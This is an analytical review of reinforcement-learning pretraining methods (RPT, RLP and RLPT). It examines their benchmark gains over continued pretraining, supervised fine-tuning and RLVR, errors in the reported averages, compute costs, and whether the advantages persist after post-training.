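Compared with continued pretraining, RLPT raised the average on the five mathematics tests by 3.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 4.3 for Qwen3-8B and 4.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. MATH-500 gives the best evidence because it has 500 problems and the three models' gains are similar: 5.4, 4.8 and 6.5 points. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps of that size on all three models. The gains on AMC23 look larger, at 6 to 10 points, but the scores are consistent with a test of only 40 problems with eight answers each, so a 10-point gain equals four problems. Part of RLPT's lead also arises because continued pretraining lowered scores that the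 cold start had raised, which makes it a weaker baseline than it sounds.

The two papers' scores are hard to compare directly. Both groups tested Qwen3-1.7B-Base before any further training, with the same number of samples per question. Their averages over the eight tests are only about a point apart (30.3 and 29.2), but scores on individual tests differ more. GSM8K is 54.16 in one paper and 58.89 in the other, and Minerva Math is 15.30 and 11.21. Differences in prompts, sampling settings or answer checking can evidently change a single score by 4 or 5 points.

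Gains on AIME, the hardest mathematics test, are small and rest on few correct answers. In the 2026 RLPT experiments, each AIME25 score is based on 240 answers, eight to each of 30 problems. Qwen3-1.7B got 9 right after continued pretraining and 17 after RLPT, while Qwen3-8B got 42 and 47. RLPT did not help Llama-3.2-3B, which got 4 right before further training, 3 after continued pretraining and 2 after RLPT, though a loss of two answers is too small to mean much. For RLP, the rise from 2.25 to 5.02 is less than one extra problem out of 30.

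The best AIME results come from the September 2025 version of RLPT. Qwen3-4B gained 5.3 points on AIME25 and 6.6 on the 2024 edition (20.6 to 27.2), about two problems on each. Li and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem in this version, which removes most of the randomness in the answers but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems. They measured these gains from the cold start. Some of the gain may also come from the question-and-answer data in that version's training mix rather than from predicting ordinary text. Pass@8 rose less than pass@1: by 5.0 points on the 2024 problems, 1.4 on the 2025 problems and under 1 point on the three other mathematics tests.

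Dong and colleagues trained RPT on competition mathematics but published little about the resulting mathematics scores. On the 200 test questions for their fine-tuning experiment, taken from a collection of reasoning problems called Skywork-OR1, RPT scored 56.3 before any fine-tuning, compared with 51.2 for its starting model. A 5.1-point gap on 200 questions could be due to chance, even if the two models tend to fail on the same questions. The model that received continued pretraining on the same text fell to 10.7, which suggests that its training run broke down and that it is probably not a useful baseline. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 86.0 to 91.5, apparently also on 200 questions. Both scores rose, but neither result is strong evidence by itself.

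### General knowledge and reasoning

RPT also raised scores outside mathematics, on SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. Dong and colleagues tested the comparison models in two modes. In ordinary prediction mode, a model answers without writing any reasoning. In reasoning mode, it can write up to 12,288 tokens before it answers.

| RPT | SuperGPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, no reasoning | 32.0 | 48.4 |
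| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, no reasoning | 37.2 | 56.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reasoning | 36.1 | 68.9 |
| After RPT (14B), reasoning | 39.0 | 71.1 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the training, because the model size and answering mode are the same in both. RPT added 2.9 points on SuperGPQA and 2.2 on MMLU-Pro.

Dong and colleagues also make a much larger claim, that the 14B model beat the 32B model by 7 points on SuperGPQA and about 22 on MMLU-Pro, but by their own scores the leads are 1.8 and 14.6 points. The claimed figures match the leads over the 14B starting model when it answers without reasoning (7.0 and 22.7), so the text appears to name the wrong model.

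Even the corrected lead is misleading, because the RPT model reasoned before answering and the 32B model did not. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning alone raised the 14B model's score from 48.4 to 68.9 before any RPT, already 12.4 points above the 32B model. Only the last 2.2 points of the 14.6-point lead came with RPT. The 32B model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is also a distilled reasoning model, so it would presumably score much higher if allowed to reason, but Dong and colleagues give no score for it in that mode. On SuperGPQA, the 14B model with reasoning but without RPT was still 1.1 points behind the 32B model without reasoning, so it took the lead only with RPT, though again under unequal conditions.

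The gains of 2 to 3 points are close to the limit of what these tests can detect. If Dong and colleagues used about 200 questions per subject, as the scores suggest, each overall score has a standard error of about 1 point. Two independent scores would then have to differ by roughly 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.7 on SuperGPQA to be significant, and by less if both models tend to miss the same questions. Chance is a less likely explanation because the gains were broad. Although the training text was all mathematics, scores rose in 12 of the 14 subjects on MMLU-Pro and in 10 of the 13 disciplines on SuperGPQA. With about 200 questions per subject, the individual changes don't mean much. On MMLU-Pro, business rose by 6.5 points, health by 4.0 and law by 2.5. On SuperGPQA, education rose by 9.5 points and management fell by 3.5. Economics fell on both tests.

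RLP's advantage over continued pretraining is far greater on general knowledge than on mathematics. Hatamizadeh and colleagues combine MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond into what they call a science average, although MMLU and MMLU-Pro also cover law, history and other subjects. With greedy scoring, this average was 34.5 for the untouched 1.7B model, 32.0 after continued pretraining and 39.7 after RLP. With sampled scoring, the figures were 32.1, 29.8 and 36.7. RLP therefore leads continued pretraining by 7.7 or 6.9 points, but about a third of that lead arises because continued pretraining lowered the model's score. RLP gained about 5 points over the untouched model.

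Nearly all of the loss from continued pretraining was on MMLU, where the greedy score fell from 50.1 to 42.0. RLP raised it to 56.1. The test has 14,079 questions, so changes of 8 and 6 points are far outside sampling error. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak knowledge scores to a skew in the general text, but that explanation is incomplete because RLP used the same text and the scores rose.

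RLPT's advantage over continued pretraining was about as large on knowledge tests as in mathematics. Its average on the three knowledge tests was higher by 4.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.0 for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. But Llama's knowledge average after RLPT was 1.1 points lower than that of the untouched model. MMLU rose by only 0.4 points and MMLU-Pro by 1.7, while GPQA-Diamond fell from 26.26 to 20.83. This is the clearest case in the 2026 paper of RLPT adding little general knowledge to a model that had already been through extensive post-training.

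The most consistent gains across the studies are on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. RPT raised MMLU-Pro scores, and RLP and RLPT raised scores on both tests for every model in the main experiments, compared with either the starting model or continued pretraining. The September 2025 results for RLPT mostly agree. Qwen3-4B gained 3.0 points on MMLU and 5.1 on MMLU-Pro over its cold start, and Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 and 3.4. Llama-3.2-3B-Base gained 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro, but its MMLU score stayed at 59.4.

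Li and colleagues included three other general tests in that version. Qwen3-4B gained 2.0 points on SuperGPQA (32.3 to 34.3), 1.0 on OlympiadBench (51.7 to 52.7), which has olympiad-level science problems, and 6.0 on KOR-Bench (50.7 to 56.7), a set of reasoning puzzles meant to depend little on prior knowledge. The other two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama, gained between 0.3 and 3.4 points on these tests. The improvement is fairly broad, but the gain on KOR-Bench was much smaller for Qwen3-8B (0.6 points) and Llama (0.3 points).

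Results on GPQA-Diamond are much less consistent than those on the larger knowledge tests. Most of the small models scored about 25% before and after training, the score expected from guessing. For the 1.7B model, RLP raised the greedy score by 3.0 points and lowered the sampled score by 0.5. RLPT beat continued pretraining by 7.6 points on the same starting model, mainly because the model scored only 18.4% after continued pretraining. That is well below the guessing rate, which suggests that many responses contained no valid choice. Real differences were easier to see in larger models. Qwen3-8B scored 42.6% after RLPT and 35.7% after continued pretraining.

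### Larger models and an early checkpoint

The largest gain in the RLP paper is for the 12B model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to the checkpoint at 19.8 trillion tokens and compared the result with the finished model, which was trained in the ordinary way on a further 200 billion tokens. The overall average was 42.81 for the finished model and 61.32 for the RLP model.

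Most of the difference is on the knowledge tests, where the sampled average was 32.5 for the finished model and 61.4 after RLP. The mathematics results were mixed. After RLP, GSM8K was 13.7 points higher and Minerva Math 16.9, but AMC23 was 13.4 points lower (57.19 against 70.63) and MATH-500 was 1.3 points lower. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so chance could just about produce a gap of 13 points, and RLP may not have harmed competition mathematics. But RLP did not improve it in this run, even though the mathematics average rose from 61.4 to 65.3.

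The finished model's scores also look odd. It solved 80% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 72% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. With greedy decoding, it scored within one answer of the result expected from guessing on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, and lower than the original 1.7B model on MMLU-Pro. A model that can do competition mathematics should do better than this, so it probably got some questions wrong by failing to present an answer in the expected form.

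Qwen3-14B-Base started from more ordinary scores, and its gains were smaller and more even. After RLP on one billion tokens of general text, its overall average rose from 60.66 to 65.00. Scores improved on every test under every scoring method, by 1.9 to 3.7 points in mathematics and by 3.7 to 7.8 on the knowledge tests. This is evidence that the method does not only help weak models. However, the 14B model was not compared with a version given continued pretraining, which alone had produced most of the 1.7B model's gain in mathematics. The knowledge gains are easier to credit to RLP, because continued pretraining on the same mix had lowered the 1.7B model's scores on those tests.

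For the early 12B checkpoint, trained on only 4 trillion tokens, the overall average doubled from 12.05 to 24.08. This time mathematics gained more than knowledge, rising from 21.9 to 50.1, while the knowledge averages rose by only 1.6 points with greedy scoring and 6.3 with sampled scoring. These knowledge scores are poor measures of knowledge. With greedy decoding, the checkpoint scored 11.6% on MMLU before RLP and 13.1% after, although random guessing would score 25%, so most of its responses must have lacked an answer that the checker could accept. GSM8K rose from 29.6 to 81.4, but the checkpoint may well have been better at mathematics than its starting score indicated, because it so often failed to give a usable answer.

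### Errors in the RLP averages

Hatamizadeh and colleagues divided the sum of five mathematics scores by six, so the averages they print for the 1.7B model are too low. They report 24.35 for the untouched model, 30.77 after continued pretraining and 31.74 after RLP, but the correct averages are 29.22, 36.92 and 38.08. An appendix table about context length gives the correct figure for continued pretraining. Several other tables leave out AIME25 and divide by four, which raises the untouched model's average to 35.96. Readers who compare averages across these tables could mistake a change in the formula for an effect of training.

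Correcting the division barely changes the headline gains. The overall average becomes 32.9 for continued pretraining and 38.1 for RLP, which makes RLP's gain over continued pretraining 16% instead of the 17% reported on the project page.

The double weight on the knowledge tests matters more. If each of the eight tests counts once, with sampled scores throughout, the averages are 30.3 for the untouched model, 34.2 for continued pretraining and 37.6 for RLP. RLP's relative gain over the untouched model is then 24%, higher than the published figure, but its gain over continued pretraining falls to 10%, or 3.3 points. The published weighting favours RLP in the second comparison, which is the fairer one, because it gives extra weight to the tests on which continued pretraining did badly.

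For the 12B model, the mathematics average correctly divides the sum of four scores by four. Hatamizadeh and colleagues understate the relative gain as 35%, when a rise from 42.81 to 61.32 is 43%. Their weighting of the tests overstates the gain, however, and counting each of the seven tests once would give a rise from 49.0 to 63.6, or 30%.

### More training and longer thoughts

Longer training on held-out text sometimes raised scores only slightly. In the 2026 RLPT experiments, quadrupling the training from 128 to 512 steps raised Qwen3-1.7B's average by 0.9 points, from 41.69 to 42.59. In the September 2025 version, Li and colleagues fitted power-law curves to benchmark scores and saw strong potential for further gains. Scores can keep rising along such a curve even as each extra point requires far more training than the last.

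RLP shows no clear benefit from a longer run either. On averages that leave out AIME25, the 1.7B model scored 34.2 before RLP. Six runs on 170 million tokens each, with different texts, scored between 40.7 and 43.4, and the run on one billion tokens of the general mix scored 40.9. Because the texts differed, this doesn't prove that the extra training didn't help, but a short run was enough for almost all of the improvement. The number of thoughts sampled at each position also made little difference. The overall average, this time with the knowledge tests counted once, was 41.4 with four thoughts and 42.2 with sixteen.

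The length of the thoughts had a far larger effect. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited thoughts to 64 tokens, the overall average fell to 11.5, from 34.0 for the untouched model, and GSM8K fell from 54.2 to 2.8. The average was 24.7 with a limit of 512 tokens and passed the untouched model's only once the limit reached 1,024 tokens (38.9). It rose to 42.2 with 2,048 tokens and barely any further with 4,096. Short limits probably taught the model to stop writing before it had finished a solution, although it is unclear from the paper whether the same limit applied during testing.

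## Which baselines does it beat, and at what computing cost?

Reinforcement learning on hidden text scores higher than continued pretraining on the same text, and RLP also scored higher in one test with roughly equal compute. But in the runs with usable figures, it took roughly 30 to 60 times as much compute as ordinary training. In an independent comparison from August 2026, a better-designed form of supervised fine-tuning scored higher than both RPT and RLPT with a fraction of the compute.

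### Continued pretraining on the same text

Li and colleagues put each model through a cold start and then trained it further, either with RLPT or with continued pretraining on the same web text. Their appendix also gives the scores after the cold start alone. From there, RLPT raised the scores and continued pretraining lowered them, so RLPT's lead is the sum of its own gain and the other method's loss.

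| Average over eight tests | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 29.21 | 42.87 | 34.16 |
| Cold start only | 40.03 | 58.70 | 33.41 |
| Cold start, then continued pretraining | 38.45 | 56.89 | 31.32 |
| Cold start, then RLPT | 42.59 | 61.47 | 35.92 |
| **RLPT's lead over continued pretraining** | 4.14 | 4.58 | 4.60 |
| Lost by continued pretraining | 1.58 | 1.81 | 2.09 |
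| Gained by RLPT | 2.56 | 2.77 | 2.51 |

Around 40% of the lead comes from the baseline making performance worse. RLPT itself added 2.5 to 2.8 points across the three models, less than the headline figure. For the two Qwen models, the cold start accounts for most of the gain, 15.8 of 18.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 10.8 of 13.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

RLPT's mathematics results look weaker when compared with the cold start. On MATH-500, RLPT led continued pretraining by about 5 to 6 points, but led the cold start by only 3.6, 1.8 and 3.2 points. On MMLU, its gains over the cold start were 1.9, 3.3 and 3.3 points, which are harder to attribute to chance because the test is so large.

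The order of the stages also put continued pretraining at a disadvantage. Developers normally train a model on raw text first and teach it to follow instructions afterwards. Here the model learned to follow instructions in the cold start, then trained on a billion tokens of web pages before being tested. Li and colleagues attribute its losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns from new text, and argue that reinforcement learning causes less of it. Continued pretraining before the cold start would have been a fairer baseline.

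The weakness in RLP's baseline is different, as it was trained with only a few small updates. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP and continued pretraining on the same 170 million tokens of Nemotron-CrossThink, and RLP led by 8.3 points (43.36 to 35.01). However, continued pretraining used batches of six million tokens, so it updated the model only about 28 times, while RLP made 200 updates. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, peaked at one millionth, a tenth of what Li and colleagues used for their cold start. This training could change the model only slightly, and the baseline's average rose by less than a point. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tried giving the baseline a longer context on their general text, but this lowered the overall average from 32.90 to 30.83.

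RPT's only baseline of this kind, which Dong and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiment, broke down during training.

### Continued pretraining with the same compute

Equal text is a generous comparison for reinforcement learning, because writing 16 thoughts about a passage takes far more computation than reading it once. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore also gave continued pretraining six billion tokens of Nemotron-CrossThink, 35 times as much text as RLP had, to equalise the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs). They estimate RLP's cost in tokens with this formula:

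T = (thoughts per prompt × sequence length × prompts per step × steps) + input tokens

With the paper's settings, this gives 16 × 2,048 × 512 × 200, or 3.36 billion, plus 0.17 billion input tokens, for a total of about 3.5 billion, not six billion. Their sequence length probably includes the prompt as well as the thought. The prompts average about 1,660 tokens, and counting each one 16 times adds 2.7 billion tokens, which brings the total to 6.2 billion.

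Six billion tokens of ordinary training is a reasonable match for RLP's compute, though not the rigorous upper bound that Hatamizadeh and colleagues claim. They argue that counting generated tokens and training tokens equally overstates RLP's compute, because generating a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, while training on one takes about 6N. But RLP also trains the model on the thoughts it generates, so each thought token takes about 8N. If every thought ran to the full 2,048 tokens, RLP would use as much compute as ordinary training on at least seven billion tokens. Shorter thoughts would use less.

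With six billion tokens, continued pretraining raised the average from 34.19 to 38.04. RLP reached 43.36, and its lead was similar in mathematics (5.9 points) and on the knowledge tests (4.8 with greedy scoring and 5.3 with sampled). The extra text closed only about 3 points of the original 8.3-point gap. This is the best evidence that RLP's advantage comes from more than extra compute, although the baseline's learning rate was still very low.

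The test covers one small model and one reasoning dataset, and the result might not hold for general text. On the general pretraining mix, Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the methods only on equal amounts of text, and RLP led in mathematics by about 1 point. On Nemotron-CrossThink, increasing continued pretraining from 170 million to six billion tokens raised its mathematics average by 6.8 points. A similar increase in general text could easily erase RLP's lead in mathematics. RLP's lead on the knowledge tests would probably be harder to erase, because continued pretraining on the general mix lowered those scores.

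RLP leads the compute-matched baseline by 5.32 points, but the paper misquotes this result in two places. A paragraph on training time gives the baseline's score as 35.60 and RLP's lead as 7.76 points, but 35.60 is the score from the run on one billion tokens of the general mix. Another paragraph compares the baseline with an RLP score of 42.13, which comes from training on web pages instead of Nemotron-CrossThink.

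For the 12B model, the baseline had more compute than RLP. At 35 times the compute per token, RLP's 250 million tokens used about as much compute as nine billion tokens of ordinary training, less than 5% of the 200 billion extra tokens that the finished Nemotron model received. But the finished model's odd scores make it hard to tell how much better the RLP model was.

### GPU hours

Li and colleagues measured computing time in GPU hours (one graphics processor running for an hour). For Qwen3-1.7B, one pass over the billion-token sample takes 51 GPU hours with continued pretraining and 26,126 with RLPT, about 512 times as many. They call this a fundamental limitation. However, their RLPT run covered only 6% of a pass, so it must have taken roughly 1,500 GPU hours, or 30 times the baseline's 51.

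Hatamizadeh and colleagues report a much smaller slowdown of 2.25 times. On 32 GPUs, a step of supervised fine-tuning on 512 examples took 5.54 seconds and a step of RLP took 12.47 seconds.

| Method | Comparison with ordinary training | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RLPT | GPU hours for a full pass over the same text | 512 |
| RLPT | GPU hours for the run in the paper, against a full pass of continued pretraining | about 30 |
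| RLP | Estimated FLOPs for the same text | about 35 |
| RLP | Seconds per step of 512 examples | 2.25 |

The gap between 512 and 2.25 comes mainly from the number of predictions. A full pass of RLPT covers nine million sentences, or one for every 110 tokens of text. The model writes eight responses for each sentence, and the judge must process every one. RLP makes one prediction per document, or one for every 1,660 tokens. Scoring every token would multiply the compute for RLP's rollouts by more than a thousand.

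The 2.25 figure also seems to understate the compute RLP needs on its own training text. By the paper's FLOP estimate, RLP uses about 35 times as much compute as ordinary training on the same documents. The timing test used a context length of 32,000 tokens, so the supervised examples may have been much longer than the RLP prompts, and a supervised step on short documents would have been faster. The thoughts were probably short too, because producing 8,192 thoughts of 2,048 tokens in 12.47 seconds would require each GPU to generate 42,000 tokens per second, with no time left for training.

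GPU hours are hard to compare between papers. RLP and RLPT both generate 8,192 responses per step, but an RLPT step took about 3 GPU hours and an RLP step in the timing test took 0.11. RLPT's judge, a model with 120 billion parameters, accounts for some of the difference. Hardware may account for more, but Li and colleagues do not name theirs.

They also compared RLPT and continued pretraining at equal GPU hours, up to 200, and RLPT scored higher. In 200 GPU hours, continued pretraining could make about four passes over the text, and RLPT could take fewer than 70 steps. The chart's scale ends at 41.0, so RLPT had gained at most about 1 point over the cold start's 40.03. Continued pretraining scored below 40.03, so it made the cold-start model worse, and beating it is little evidence that RLPT is worth the extra compute.

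Each point RLPT gained also took more compute as training went on. The first 128 steps added 1.7 points to the cold start's average in about 380 GPU hours, while the last 0.9 points took about 1,140 GPU hours.

### RPT, RLP and RLPT against one another

Two of the papers compare their own method with the others, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and each finds its own method best.

| | RPT | RLP | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
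| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, same documents (OmniMATH) | 41.69 | 43.35 | – |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, same number of scored tokens (Nemotron-CrossThink) | 35.68 | 42.86 | – |
| Li and colleagues, web text | 38.99 | 37.55 | 42.59 |

In the first comparison, both methods trained on the same documents, but RPT scored several tokens in each and RLP only one. RPT therefore had more feedback, yet RLP still led by 1.7 points. In the second, which the paper calls FLOP-matched, Hatamizadeh and colleagues equalised the number of scored tokens, and RLP's lead grew to 7.2 points. (The printed averages are slightly off. The mathematics and science figures beside them average 35.52 and 42.36, so the lead should be 6.8.)

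In the second comparison, RPT raised the mathematics average by only 0.7 points over the untouched model. This is probably because a base model rarely puts the exact token in the box, so most prompts give RPT no training signal, while RLP's graded reward can still rank the thoughts. The test shows that RPT works poorly on a base model with few scored tokens, but this may not apply to Dong and colleagues' original setup, which started from a reasoning model.

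Li and colleagues reproduced RPT by training their cold-start model on web text. The average score fell from 40.03 to 38.99. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but MMLU fell by 4.3 points and MMLU-Pro by 3.3. In the original study, which trained on competition mathematics, RPT had raised the MMLU-Pro score. At high-entropy tokens, several words would fit equally well more often in web text than in mathematics, so a reward for matching the exact token may have been mostly noise.

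The RLP scores in the same comparison come from the RLP paper. The RLP model had no cold start, and the cold start alone scored 40.03, higher than RLP's 37.55. RLPT's 5-point lead over RLP is therefore not evidence that predicting sentences works better than predicting tokens. Li and colleagues say they evaluated all methods under the same settings, but the two papers report different scores for the same model before further training. A fair ranking would need all three methods to start from the same model and train on the same text.

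### An independent comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, came closer to this by re-implementing RPT and RLPT on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They did not test RLP. Their criticism of the earlier studies is that the supervised baselines trained on ordinary text alone. A developer who wants a reasoning model would also have examples of written-out reasoning, and could train on both. (They list RLPT as having no supervised baseline at all, which is true only of the September 2025 version.)

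They used two sets of data from the Art of Problem Solving website. One had 421,000 short solutions, which give the derivation but not the thinking behind it. The other had 152,000 problems with long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, all ending in the right answer. They trained five models:

- **Reasoning only:** supervised fine-tuning on the long chains of thought.
- **RPT and RLPT:** the reasoning-only model, followed by reinforcement learning to predict hidden parts of the short solutions.
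- **Sequential:** supervised fine-tuning on the short solutions and then on the long chains of thought.
- **Mixed:** supervised fine-tuning on both sets together.

All five then went through the same RLVR stage on mathematics problems. The mathematics column below averages scores on six competition sets: three years of AIME, two years of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and a set of olympiad problems called IMO-Answer.

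| | Mathematics before RLVR | Mathematics after RLVR | GPQA-Diamond after RLVR | MMLU-Pro after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 48.9 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 74.0 |
| RPT | 50.8 | 64.2 | 57.7 | 74.0 |
| RLPT | 51.2 | 63.6 | 56.3 | 74.9 |
| Sequential | 48.5 | 51.7 | 54.6 | 71.1 |
| Mixed | 24.6 | 67.4 | 61.0 | 75.8 |

The results, measured before RLVR, partly replicate the original studies. RPT raised the mathematics average by 1.9 points over the starting model and RLPT raised it by 2.3, close to the gains of 2.5 to 2.8 that Li and colleagues found over their cold start. The gains in general knowledge did not reappear, and MMLU-Pro fell from 74.9 to 73.5 with RPT and to 70.3 with RLPT. The fall with RLPT may have occurred because all the training text was mathematical. This does not explain the fall with RPT as well, because Dong and colleagues reported a gain on MMLU-Pro after training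 with RPT only on mathematics.

Whether reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning depends on how the supervised method uses the data. After RLVR, RPT scored 12.6 points higher than sequential training but 3.1 points lower than mixed training. Sequential training did worse than leaving out the short solutions altogether. Before RLVR, mixed training scored very poorly and ranked last, mainly because the model confused the two answer formats.

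RPT and RLPT each took over 60 times as many GPU hours as supervised fine-tuning on the same short solutions. Because reinforcement learning is so slow, they also covered much less of the text, so mixed training could have scored higher simply because it covered more. To check this, Tang and colleagues added a stage of RPT or RLPT to the mixed model, which had already trained on all the short solutions, and then ran RLVR. The mathematics average fell slightly, from 67.4 to 66.3 with RPT and 66.2 with RLPT, and scores on the three general tests also fell.

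Mixed training's three-point lead over RPT was measured on roughly 200 competition problems, so it could be partly luck. Most of the lead came from HMMT and IMO-Answer. The two methods tied on AIME 2024, and RLPT beat both on AIME 2026. Even if they had tied overall, mixed training would be the better choice because it used a sixtieth of the compute.

Tang and colleagues tried only one ratio of short solutions to long chains of thought, and all their text was mathematics, so their result is little evidence about web pages. Their versions of the methods also differ from the originals; for instance, they limited RPT's responses to 2,000 tokens instead of 8,192. Finally, mixed training requires a supply of long chains of thought, usually from a stronger model, whereas RLP's main experiments started from base models without such a supply.

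### Text with the reasoning written in

Developers can also add reasoning to ordinary text before training on it. A language model writes out the thinking that might lie behind each passage, and the model in training learns from the expanded text by next-token prediction. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports consistent gains from this approach with up to 100 billion training tokens, especially on reasoning tasks. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a similar method for the later part of pretraining, in which a teacher model inserts thoughts at suitable points in each chunk of text without changing the original words.

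This would be a hard baseline for RPT, RLP and RLPT to beat because it also teaches a model to think about ordinary text, but it needs only one set of thoughts per passage and no trial and error. None of the three papers includes it. In a fair test, the model would write the thoughts for its own training text, since thoughts from a stronger teacher would pass on some of the teacher's ability.

### Reinforcement learning on real questions

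RLVR is the most natural baseline, since it uses the same algorithm with real questions in place of hidden text. It can work early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems raised the GSM8K score of a one-billion-parameter model from about 2% to 18% when the model had been pretrained on only four billion tokens. RLP's large GSM8K gain on the early Nemotron checkpoint therefore needs to be compared with RLVR on the same checkpoint, because the gain may have come from reinforcement learning in general.

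Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include this kind of control in *LoopRPT*, comparing their method with both continued pretraining and RLVR using the same checkpoint, data and number of steps. But LoopRPT is for models that reason by passing their internal state through the same layers several times, without writing out their reasoning, and its training includes a form of next-token prediction. It is too different from RPT and RLP to replace the missing comparison.

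The scores in Li and colleagues' appendix allow a rough comparison of RLVR with RLPT. One set of models had a cold start and then RLVR on the MATH training set, as a baseline for a later experiment. The other set had the same cold start and then only RLPT.

| | Cold start, then RLPT | Cold start, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, all eight tests | 42.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 42.4 | 42.8 |
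| Qwen3-1.7B, knowledge | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, all eight tests | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, knowledge | 62.1 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all eight tests | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, knowledge | 40.6 | 37.2 |

(Another table in the paper attributes the Llama scores in the last column to the model without a cold start.)

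The overall averages for RLPT and RLVR are within a point of each other on all three models. RLVR used 15,000 prompts (two passes over 7,500 problems) and RLPT used 524,000, with eight responses to each prompt in both cases. RLVR was better in mathematics by 0.5 to 2 points, which is unsurprising because it trained on mathematics problems from the same collection as MATH-500. RLPT was better on the knowledge tests by 1 to 3 points, though for the two smaller models much of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, where they score close to or below the guessing rate.

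If a developer already has a few thousand problems with answers, RLVR therefore seems to reach the same average score with much less compute. The case for RLPT is stronger when such problems are scarce, or when gaining a point or two on tests like MMLU is worth the extra compute.

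## Does the advantage survive later fine-tuning?

Most of the advantages survive, but many shrink. RLP and RLPT scored 4 to 5 points higher on average than continued pretraining before post-training, and 1 to 3 points higher afterwards. RPT kept its lead over its starting model, but the test was too small to be strong evidence. The main exception is the independent study by Tang and colleagues, where the leads in mathematics grew, though a supervised method that used less compute still scored higher.

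### The post-training recipes

In all four studies, the researchers put the model trained to predict hidden text and its comparison models through identical post-training, then test them all again.

| | RPT | RLP | RLPT | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None | About 456,000 reasoning examples (OpenThoughts) | None | None at this stage |
| RLVR problems | 256 (Skywork-OR1) | 7,500 (MATH) | 7,500 (MATH) | About 17,000 (DAPO-Math-17K) |
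| Passes over the problems | 15 | 1 | 2 | Not given |

Only Hatamizadeh and colleagues add a supervised stage to RLVR, with what are presumably 456,024 examples (printed as "45,6024"). They report no scores between the two stages, so it is unclear which one narrowed RLP's lead. Their RLVR stage was short. It made one pass over 7,500 problems with a batch size of 1,024, which is about seven updates if the batch size refers to problems and more if it refers to responses. Li and colleagues made about 117 updates, and Dong and colleagues made 60.

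### Leads before and after

| Method and model | Compared with | Lead before (points) | Lead after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, 14B | Starting model | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| RLP, Qwen3-1.7B | Untouched model | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| RLP, Qwen3-1.7B | Continued pretraining | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| RLP, Nemotron 12B | Finished model | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| RLPT, Qwen3-1.7B | Continued pretraining | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| RLPT, Qwen3-8B | Continued pretraining | 4.6 | 3.4 |
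| RLPT, Llama-3.2-3B | Continued pretraining | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| RLPT, Qwen3-1.7B | Cold start only | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| RLPT, Qwen3-8B | Cold start only | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| RLPT, Llama-3.2-3B | Cold start only | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| RPT, 30B (Tang and colleagues, mathematics) | Reasoning only | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| RLPT, 30B (Tang and colleagues, mathematics) | Reasoning only | 2.3 | 4.7 |

The RLP rows use the published averages. Correcting the division error in the mathematics averages for the 1.7B model changes its leads after post-training by only 0.1 points.

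The lead shrank when the comparison was with an untouched base model, a model given continued pretraining, or the finished Nemotron model. Each of these had some scores before post-training that looked too low for its abilities. The lead held steady or grew when the comparison model could already reason and present its answers properly. This suggests that post-training fixed the weaker baselines more than it weakened what RLP and RLPT had taught.

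The clearest evidence comes from the RLPT results, where RLVR added the most to the continued-pretraining versions and the least to the RLPT versions. For Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the average score by 4.9 points after continued pretraining, 1.9 after the cold start and 1.7 after RLPT. For Llama, the gains were 5.1, 2.5 and 2.2 points. Continued pretraining had left both models below their cold-start scores, but after RLVR they finished 1.4 and 0.5 points above the cold-start versions. For Qwen3-8B, the continued-pretraining version still finished 1.1 points below the cold-start version.

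Two passes over 7,500 mathematics problems could hardly have retaught a model everything it had forgotten, so some of the loss that Li and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting must have been easy to reverse. The comparison with the cold start is therefore more informative, and there RLPT keeps an advantage of a little over 2 points on all three models.

The 0.9-point lead over continued pretraining for Qwen3-1.7B is too small to mean much. Each AMC23 problem counts for 2.5 points on that test and 0.3 points in the eight-test average, so three more correct answers on AMC23 would account for the whole lead.

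### Mathematics and general knowledge

RLPT's lead over continued pretraining shrank in both subjects, but on the Qwen models it shrank less in general knowledge. The next table gives the average leads, all from sampled scores.

| | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPT, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| RLPT, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
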